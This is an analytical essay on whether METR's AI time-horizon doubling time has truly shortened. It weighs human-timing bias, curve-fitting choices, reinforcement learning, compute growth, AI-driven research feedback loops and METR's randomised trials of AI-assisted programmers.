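If the people METR timed were systematically slow or fast, all the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. At the recent pace, this would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by about four months, but it would not change the doubling time.

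ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the human times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy tasks. Correcting them would raise the horizons of recent models more than those of old ones, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR's estimate.

Witkin argues for a bias in the opposite direction and concludes that the human times are inflated, possibly by a lot. METR recruited the testers for its HCAST tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful timings for each task. It paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus, so he thinks most had a financial reason to work slowly. Many also worked outside their speciality. In a sample of 50 recordings, testers spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things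 like how to forward a port.

Such inflation would not affect the doubling time if it were proportionally the same for every task, but Witkin thinks it is probably greater for long tasks. Nobody can do a very short task much faster than METR's testers, but a specialist might finish a "long" one in a fraction of the time. More accurate timings would then reduce the lengths of long tasks by a larger proportion than those of short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time.

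METR gave no comment for Witkin's article, but Kwa replied to this kind of objection in a January note for METR. He argues that because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. The arithmetic supports him on the long-run trend. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If METR overstated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of five and that of the shortest not at all, 2.3 of those doublings would be spurious, and the true doubling time would be about a fifth longer.

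His reply is weaker for the recent trend, which covers a much narrower range of horizons. From the November 2023 GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings. Removing 2.3 of them lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 months to 5.1. If METR overstated the length of the long tasks by a factor of 18, the doubling time would be 7.8 months and the shortening would disappear.

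Outside contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers of METR's own code. But that comparison is extreme, because the maintainers already knew the code, whereas the AI agents, like the contractors, started with little more than the instructions. A specialist would probably also do short tasks somewhat faster, and only the difference between the speed-ups on short and long tasks affects the doubling time. Still, the objection is stronger than METR's reply suggests, and nobody can settle it while METR has human timings for so few of the longest tasks.

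### Is the trend a product of the formula?

The pseudonymous writer shash42 argues in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend. METR also tends to measure only models that it expects to push the frontier, and developers are trying to improve on just this kind of task.

Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a model's time horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of its total score on METR's tasks. If each new model adds a similar number of points, the horizon grows by a similar factor each time, which produces steady doubling. The smooth exponential may therefore come partly from the way METR converts scores into hours.

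The shortening is harder to explain by the choice of formula. A formula that turns steady gains in score into steady doubling gives a constant doubling time, so the doubling time falls only if the models' scores rise faster. A reply posted under *How to game the METR plot* says that many other curves also give an exponential trend. One individual's reanalysis, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, replaced the logistic curve with a method that assumes only that success rates never rise as tasks get longer. On 18 leading models, it again found a doubling time of roughly four months.

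The choice of formula matters more for forecasts. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results. The curves predicted held-out data about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed widely.

### Does any scale have equal steps?

Lewis has a deeper objection, which applies to every measure of AI capability. To say that progress is accelerating, you need a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Test scores rank people reliably but are much less reliable as a measure of the distances between them. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but is not 50% better.

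Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, not in units of AI capability. Lewis notes that if each extra hour of horizon meant the same gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined, since the horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12. If each doubling meant the same gain, the step would be an ordinary one of about 1.3 doublings. The data don't show which assumption is correct, so a halving of the doubling time doesn't show that AI capability is improving twice as fast.

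Epoch AI's index avoids this problem only by assuming a logistic curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. The curve determines how much a rise from 27% to 50% counts compared with one from 50% to 88%. Lewis accepts that a different curve would not change the broad picture. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks around what current and near-future models can almost do. If newer benchmarks have questions in a narrower range of difficulty, a small improvement in the models produces a large jump in scores. He suggests that this could have caused the 2024 acceleration in both METR's chart and Epoch AI's index, so the agreement between them may not confirm either one.

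In his note for METR, Kwa says that its staff mostly write tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage in a year or two, and he acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. He defends the time horizon as an intuitive way to compare AI with people, but he does not claim that its scale has equal steps, and he adds that doubling it does not double how much work AI can automate.

Lewis's argument limits what the shortening can prove, but it does not show that the scale caused the shortening. Stretching or squeezing the scale can straighten any single bend in the trend. The leading models pass each task length only once, so their results alone cannot show whether a bend comes from the scale or from a real change in the pace of AI progress. Models from developers further behind could help, because they reach the same lengths later. They should speed up at the same task length as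 the leaders did if the scale caused the bend, or at about the same date if the pace of progress changed.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

Witkin uses METR's own evidence to argue that the tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, ways that real work differs from a clean test. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. The tasks also rarely penalize a single mistake, and their settings change only when the agent acts.

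Outside METR's suite, the time a task takes humans is sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Kwa mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. He doesn't know why. METR also found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks that involve understanding video.

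Defenders of the chart often point out that other benchmarks show similar exponential trends. In the comments on his article at Transformer, Witkin replies that those benchmarks have the same faults. He says that many use guessed human times, that their tasks are no more realistic, and that AI companies train their models hard to do well on all of them.

Unrealistic tasks would make the shortening misleading only if the gap between test and real performance had widened because models improved faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones. This might plausibly have happened, because any task that a computer can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and Kwa says that models train extensively on such tasks. He explains that to avoid overstating real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies use in training, which is hard. Epoch AI similarly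 warns that the metrics behind its own finding of acceleration cover skills that companies have deliberately targeted, and that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

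## Did the training of reasoning models cause the change?

The training of reasoning models probably caused most of the original shortening of the doubling time. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, about when growth sped up, and on most measures they have improved two to three times faster than earlier models. But several things changed in those months, and public data can't fully separate their effects. If reinforcement learning did cause the change, growth should slow once companies can no longer scale it up. By November 2026 there was no clear sign of a slowdown.

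### How a training method can lengthen the horizon

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. This stage, pretraining, teaches the model a lot about programming but doesn't reward it for completing tasks. Developers add that reward in a later stage, reinforcement learning. Because automatic tests score the model's attempts, developers can train it on huge numbers of coding problems without anyone reading the answers. Over many rounds, the model learns habits that successful attempts share, such as running the code before submitting it or trying another approach after an error.

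These habits matter more on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has probability e of making a fatal mistake on each of a task's n steps. Its chance of finishing is (1 − e)^n, which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/e. With a 1% error rate, that is 69 steps. If the agent learns to catch half of its mistakes, it can manage 138 steps, so its horizon doubles without any new knowledge of programming. Real mistakes aren't independent, since agents tend to either pass or fail all their attempts at a task, but the calculation shows how small gains in reliability can add up over a long job.

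Developers can also let a model use more computation while it answers. A reasoning model that works longer on a problem has more chances to find a mistake. Long chains of reasoning helped earlier models less, because their errors piled up. In many set-ups, the model proposes several actions, reviews them and picks the best. In 2025 Rein told AXRP that METR's agents could use about 8 million tokens (fragments of words) on a task, which Filan compared to the text of six Bibles.

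A single round of such training would make horizons jump only once. For horizons to keep doubling at the faster rate, each new model has to get more reinforcement learning than the last. Doublings from different sources add up. A doubling time of seven months means 1.7 doublings a year. If pretraining and other improvements continue to provide those and reinforcement learning adds 1.6 more, the total is 3.3 a year, or one every 3.6 months. This could happen even if human researchers worked no faster than before and had no help from AI.

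### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures. Two were its own index, the ECI, and METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1, on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI built the other two with the same kind of exam-scoring method as the ECI. One combines mathematics benchmarks, from competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath. The other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

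Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score (or the logarithm of the horizon), t is the time in years since the first model in the data, and the other symbols are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
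| Line with an optional bend | one or two joined lines | A constant pace, or a single change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A rising pace, as fast or slow as p dictates |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that grows by a constant percentage |
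| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A pace that becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted new models, because a flexible curve can always fit past data closely. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, with at least four or five data points, and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out, a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months.

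Releasing models more often can make a company's progress look faster, so Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, a single line did clearly worse than the best curves. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on all three together. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times faster than non-reasoning models. But on WeirdML V2, a single line fitted best, with no sign of acceleration.

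### Why other upward curves fitted too

The two separate lines ranked first by only a small margin. Epoch AI tested the rankings by leaving out one model, or a block of days, at a time. It counted a curve among the best performers if it outperformed the top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. On each of the three measures, several other upward-bending curves were also among the best performers, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

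The curves are hard to tell apart because they differ so little over six months. If the ECI's pace rose smoothly from 6 to 14 points a year over two years, instead of changing all at once, it would increase by 4 points a year each year. After six months, the index would be only half a point (½ × 4 × 0.5²) above a straight line at the starting pace. Epoch AI's 90% interval for one recent model, Claude Fable 5, is more than 6 points wide. The gap would reach 8 points after two years, but in April 2026 reasoning models had existed for only 19 months.

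The April study slightly favours a single change of pace, but it doesn't rule out the continuing acceleration that a feedback loop could produce.

### Reasoning models or something else at the same time?

The reasoning and non-reasoning models come from almost separate periods. In Epoch AI's later analysis of the ECI, which uses data up to September 2026, every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025 counts as a reasoning model. So anything else that sped up progress from late 2024 could produce the same two lines. Epoch AI's April report mentions three changes that came within a few months of each other: models began to write out their reasoning, companies used more reinforcement learning, and companies used more computation to produce answers.

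For a few months, companies released both kinds of model, which allows a more direct comparison. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, R1, which it had made from the same base model using reinforcement learning. V3 scores 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, so the gap of 6.6 points is about a year of their progress. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released in February 2025, scored four points less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic released the same week.

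This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without a better base model. But comparing V3 with R1 at one moment shows only the size of the improvement, not how fast each kind of model improves.

The change may also have started too early for reasoning models to have caused it. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. OpenAI released the first reasoning models five months later.

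The change may have happened in September 2024 even though the estimated bend is in April. On 12 September, when OpenAI released o1-mini, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for non-reasoning models. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A method that fits two joined lines can't represent a jump, so it would tend to place the bend before the jump happened.

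METR's data are harder to reconcile with the dates. Rein recalls that his colleague Ben West drew the first version of METR's chart in December 2024 using only that year's models, and that it already showed a four-month doubling time. Most of that year's record-setting models came out before the first reasoning models. Some of this early growth may come from the tasks, because the leading models' time horizons were then rising through the range of 2 to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Companies may also have used reinforcement learning on coding tasks before they released models that reason at length, and Epoch AI's label would miss that earlier training.

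### Why the gains are in coding and mathematics

All three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI needed benchmarks that cover many generations of models, and few suitable ones exist outside these fields. Rein said METR focused on software because it's much easier to write a program that checks code than one that can tell whether a story is good. Tasks that a program can check are also suitable for reinforcement learning, so the measures cover the skills that this training improves most easily.

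But progress didn't speed up on WeirdML V2, which also tests programming and is scored automatically. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on. If this is right, the training sped up progress on the kind of work that METR's agents do, with tools and many chances to correct mistakes, more than it sped up progress on programming in general.

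This result is modest evidence against the other explanations. A general boost from AI-assisted research or more computing power should have raised scores on WeirdML V2 too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change in pace.

The gains might still spread to other kinds of work. Rein argues that if the training methods are general, companies could extend them to other fields largely through ordinary commercial effort. Progress in other fields was still limited in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. That result shows that models are weak at such work, but it doesn't show how fast they are improving.

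### Could more computation explain it?

Rein also suggested that exponential growth in spending and computing power may have caused the exponential growth in horizons. This would explain a steady doubling time, but not a shorter one. For the doubling time to shorten, computing power would have to grow faster, or each increase in computing power would have to bring larger gains.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, cites an estimate that computing power for training historically grew three- to fourfold a year. Time horizons grew at about the same rate, 3.3-fold a year, when they doubled every seven months. Computing power would have to grow about tenfold a year to produce a doubling time of 3.6 months on its own.

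Actual growth seems to have been slower than that. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI (2026) also estimates that the performance AI chips deliver per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. These figures imply that computing power is growing about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI.

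If horizons grew in proportion, they would double every 4.6 months at Anthropic's rate and every 5.5 months at OpenAI's. Faster growth in computing power could then explain a good part of the shortening in doubling time. But this calculation favors that explanation, because the spending covers computers that serve customers as well as those used for training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the later acceleration at Anthropic.

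*METR Time Horizons* also mentions that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, has been growing about tenfold a year. That matches the recent growth in horizons, but the author leans towards thinking the match is a coincidence, because horizons used to grow more slowly than effective compute.

Horizons may also have grown because companies spent more on running the models. According to the post, the researcher Toby Ord argues that this spending has been the main driver of recent progress. If so, growth should slow as running the models becomes too expensive.

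METR's data give little support to this view. A successful attempt at a task near a model's 50% horizon costs about 3% of what a person would cost, based on token counts from METR's runs and public prices. This share hasn't risen as models have improved. If a success counts only when it costs less than a quarter of the human price, or even less than a thirty-second, the doubling time since 2024 is still 3.0 to 3.3 months. Spending per task has risen roughly in line with the amount of human work each task represents. But token prices can fall, so computation could have increased even though the share of human cost stayed steady.

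OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation per answer than the standard versions, provide another rough check. On the ECI, o3-pro scored only half a point more than o3 in mid-2025, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5 in April 2026. From o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, the record score rose by 15.6 points a year, or 13.7 without the Pro models. The extra computation therefore sped up progress a little, but most of the gain remains without it. This comparison doesn't cover the extra computation that standard reasoning models use compared with older models.

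### Why the faster pace might be temporary

Reinforcement learning at first used only a small share of companies' training computation, so they could expand it far more quickly than their total computing power. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

The next table illustrates this with invented figures. In the table, total training computation grows fourfold each year, while reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to about half and then stays there.

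| Year | Total training computation | Share for reinforcement learning | Computation for reinforcement learning | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 400 | 7% | 28 | 28-fold |
| 2 | 1,600 | 49% | 784 | 28-fold |
| 3 | 6,400 | 49% | 3,136 | 4-fold |

Reinforcement learning grows 28-fold a year for two years, then fourfold in the third, even though the company's budget grows as fast as before. If this rapid expansion caused the extra growth in time horizons, the extra growth would disappear at about the time the expansion slowed.

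On this basis, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. According to the post, companies could probably not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly for much more than another year. In its scenario, growth begins to slow in 2026 and returns to a seven-month doubling time in 2027.

Models would keep their gains if growth slowed. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months is 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the older pace, so horizons would be about ten times longer than otherwise. That extra growth would take about two years at the older pace. The best guess in the post was a slowdown, but the post also allowed that growth could speed up further if AI tools began to accelerate research.

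### Did growth slow by November 2026?

The ECI shows no slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace was 14.8 points a year up to December 2025 and 15 points a year from then until June 2026.

No model released between early June and mid-August 2026 beat the record of 162.5 set by Claude Fable 5, which could have looked like the start of a slowdown. But Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*. Its trend line, fitted to models released up to June, predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record was just below the upper limit. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI switched the index to a new statistical method on 4 November, as listed in its *Our latest work*.

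METR's results are less clear. The 3.6-month doubling time from Kinniment and colleagues suggests no slowdown. But the longest horizon of a public model doubled about every 4.9 months between Opus 4.5 and November 2026. This could reflect a partial slowdown or the change of task suite.

Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* saw signs of a slowdown earlier, in the 80% horizons. One commented that these rose quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, then returned to their earlier pace after o3. Another remarked that Opus 4.6 was on the same straight line as o3 and GPT-5.2, although its 50% horizon had attracted a lot of attention.

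The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. The usual ratio is between a sixth and a quarter. If o3 had the usual ratio, its 80% horizon was between 20 and 30 minutes. The 80% horizon would then have doubled every 5.4 to 8 months between o3 and Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon doubled every 3.8 months. The slower growth of the 80% horizon fits the readers' claim, but the occasional failures of Opus 4.6 on very short tasks also widen the gap by raising its 50% horizon and lowering its 80% horizon.

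The predicted slowdown hadn't clearly arrived by November 2026, although under the forecast it could come as late as 2027. Companies may still have had room to expand reinforcement learning, or another source of faster growth may have begun to replace it.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. He thinks anyone who doubts that AI has already boosted researchers' work should give more weight to this explanation, because something must have caused the faster progress.

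## What would a feedback loop do to the doubling time, and was one at work in 2024?

A feedback loop probably did little to shorten the doubling time in 2024. To cut it from seven months to four, AI would have had to make software research about two and a half times as fast. The trials closest to that time found much smaller gains on real programming work, and in METR's trial AI tools slowed programmers down. A loop would also have shortened the doubling time gradually, but the horizons of 2024's models were already doubling about every four months.

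### How much faster would research have to go?

AI developers improve their models with more computing power and with better software, meaning algorithms and training methods that get more out of each unit of computation. AI assistants mainly help with the software. Suppose that software research provides a share s of all progress, and that AI help makes this research m times as fast. The remaining progress continues at its old pace, so the total pace changes by a factor of 1 − s + s·m, and the doubling time becomes

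T_new = T_old / (1 − s + s·m)

If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, progress is 1.75 times as fast. If software research provides half of all progress, m has to be 2.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75. For the doubling time to fall to 3.6 months, METR's estimate of November 2026, m would have to be 2.9.

Nobody knows s exactly, but growth rates give a rough range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects published estimates. One is that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which is a threefold gain in software efficiency. A newer estimate, which covers the whole training process, is a tenfold gain each year. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Software gains and extra computation multiply each other, so each contributes in proportion to the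 logarithm of its growth. With threefold software gains and 4.5-fold growth in computation, s = ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or 0.42. With tenfold software gains, s is 0.6.

| Share of progress from software research (s) | Research speed-up needed for 4 months | For 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.9 |

Even if all progress came from software research, AI would have had to make that research 1.75 times as fast.

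Better models can also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop and consider it obvious that such effects are already occurring at AI companies. But this loop doesn't require AI to do any research. It would affect horizons through faster growth in computing power, which probably explains only part of the drop in doubling time.

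### Work that AI cannot speed up

AI rarely speeds up a whole job. Suppose AI makes a fraction f of a researcher's work u times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The speed-up for the whole job is

m = 1 / (1 − f + f/u)

If a researcher codes for 60 of every 100 hours and AI does the coding instantly, the other 40 hours remain, so the work goes 100/40 = 2.5 times as fast. An m of 2.5 therefore requires AI to do at least 60% of the work, even if its help is instant. The required share is 67% if AI is ten times as fast as a person, 75% if it is five times as fast, and 90% if it is three times as fast.

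Researchers may not have spent that much time coding. When Thomas Kwa of METR asked people what share of researchers' time went to coding before AI, the median answer was about half. At that share, AI that made coding instant would only double a researcher's speed.

This rule is strict, because it assumes that extra code can't make up for a shortage of anything else. In practice, a researcher who can get code cheaply might run a quick test instead of thinking a design through. Kwa (2026) uses a more general formula from economics:

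U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's speed-up, β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes the coding. The elasticity of substitution σ describes how easily code can replace other work. When σ = 0, the formula reduces to the bottleneck rule above. The next table applies the formula to a researcher who spent half their time coding before AI.

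| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Largest possible speed-up | Coding speed-up needed to make the researcher 2.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 2 | impossible |
| 0.5 | 4 | 14 times |
| 1 | no limit | 6.3 times |
| 2 | no limit | 4 times |

Kwa argues that Anthropic's code output in 2026 rules out the top row for that company. But even the most favourable row requires AI to make all coding four times as fast.

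Research also needs computers to run experiments, so making researchers 2.5 times as fast would speed up research by less than that. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Redwood Research's Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with the researchers' speed-up to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, research goes 2.5 times as fast only if researchers become 5.3 times as fast (2.5^(1/0.55)). With σ = 1, that would take coding help 28 times as fast as a person.

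The weight on computing power is a guess, but experiments use a lot of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers' labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their result was inconclusive, so how much limited computing power slows AI research is still unknown.

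AI may also help with only some kinds of software improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total computation to 55% of the original, and making it infinitely efficient cuts it to 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until something improved the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt, and they expect the largest gains where it takes few resources to check whether a change worked.

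### A loop that grows with the horizon

The calculations so far use a fixed m, but in a feedback loop m rises as models improve. Suppose each doubling of the horizon makes software research another 10% faster, software provides half of progress, and the doubling time starts at seven months. The next three doublings take 6.7, 6.3 and 6.0 months. The doubling time falls below four months only after ten doublings, which take more than four and a half years.

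The change in METR's data was much quicker. The horizon doubled about four times between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. For m to go from 1 to 2.5 in four doublings, each doubling would have to make software research about 26% faster.

A loop that strong would have kept shortening the doubling time. The time horizon doubled another 4.8 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and the 27 hours of November 2026, which would have raised m from 2.5 to about 7.5 and cut the doubling time to about seven weeks. METR's November estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months. The change of task suite makes the count of doublings rough, but no plausible correction closes the gap. Either the loop was much weaker than this in 2024, or something else slowed progress by almost exactly enough to account for the difference.

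A loop also acts with a delay, which weakens it more as progress speeds up. A model can help researchers as soon as it exists, but their work raises the record horizon only after they have built and released a successor. If that takes nine months, today's progress depends on help from a model 1.3 doublings back at a seven-month doubling time, and 2.25 doublings back at a four-month doubling time. In the example with 10% per doubling, the delay lowers m by about 12% in the first case and 19% in the second.

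### Research gets harder as it advances

The loop also weakens as improvements become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at the same rate. AI has followed this pattern so far. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown threefold a year, and that research effort, in both staff and computing power, has grown roughly as fast. So each doubling of effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency.

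This means the effect of a one-off boost to research fades. Suppose each unit of research effort adds the same amount to software efficiency, and research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year. AI then makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and improves no further. The boost speeds up growth less each month, because the extra effort adds a smaller percentage to a growing total.

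| Time since the boost | Software progress compared with before | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.5 times | 4.0 months |
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 5.5 months |
| 1 year | 1.25 times | 6.2 months |
| 2 years | 1.07 times | 6.8 months |

For the doubling time to stay at four months, software efficiency would have to keep growing 2.5 times as fast as before, on a logarithmic scale. Research effort would then have to grow almost 16-fold a year (3^2.5) instead of threefold. If developers' hiring and computing power grew as before, AI would have to make research effort about five times as effective every year, or 27 times as effective over two years. The horizon has kept doubling at the faster pace since 2024, so this is a more demanding test than a single m of 2.5. How fast a boost fades depends on the assumption that each unit of effort adds the same amount. It would fade more slowly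 if past discoveries made new ones easier.

Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have studied whether a loop could overcome this brake. They ask how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, a number Davidson's models call r. If AI did all the research, doubling efficiency would effectively double the research workforce. Each doubling would then come faster than the last if r were above 1, and slower if it were below 1. They argue that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. The threefold growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues use imply an r of about 1, but estimates of r are very uncertain.

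In 2024, people still did almost all of the research, so a high r wouldn't have been enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add the link from model ability to research effort. Their condition for a loop that accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power is

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better software) > 1

They measure AI ability on the ECI. The return to research is about 1, and a 1% rise in software efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points, so the feedback loop can sustain itself only if each extra ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that each point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents arrived. At that rate, an extra point would lead to about 0.6 of a further point, then about a third of a point, and so on,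 for a total of about 2.4 points including the first.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress, but the acceleration can't sustain itself. In a summary for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration very loose and say the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link. They can't rule out a rapid and lasting acceleration in future. But the 9% comes from a period after coding agents arrived, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, so it was probably lower in 2024.

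Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines harder research with the delay. He defines a reproduction number R, much like the one for an infectious disease:

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives development and reaches a successor model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. This σ is not the elasticity in Kwa's formula. A small gain leads to larger gains in later generations if R is above 1 and dies away if R is below 1. However many researchers and chips a company adds, the gain can't grow faster than ln R / τ, where τ is the delay between a model and its successor. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of nine months, the gain takes at least 15 months to double, so even a loop with R above 1 would have been slow to show up in METR's chart.

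### How much did AI tools help programmers at the time?

The best evidence on how much AI helped programmers near 2024 comes from METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

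The programmers listed 246 real tasks averaging about two hours each, such as fixing bugs and adding features. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI couldn't make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

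Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw slowdown was 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

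Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers were too optimistic about AI and kept using it when it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the issues they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the AI tools lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The tools were also unreliable, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions.

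Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers faster. In one, by Peng and others, programmers with AI finished a coding exercise in 56% less time, and a trial by Paradis and others found a 21% reduction in time. But these tests used artificial tasks. Peng's exercise was to write a very basic web server, and similar code probably appears often in AI training data.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated its trial with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first study. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the returning programmers' time by 18% (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and the new recruits' time by 4% (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures a poor guide to the true effect. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks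 that they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any single task had taken.

The missing people and tasks are probably the ones that AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimates are too low. In its progress report, METR concludes that newer models speed programmers up. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to correct for the missing people and tasks. Under assumptions chosen to favour large gains, it estimated a speed-up of about 20%, compared with 6% in the data as a whole.

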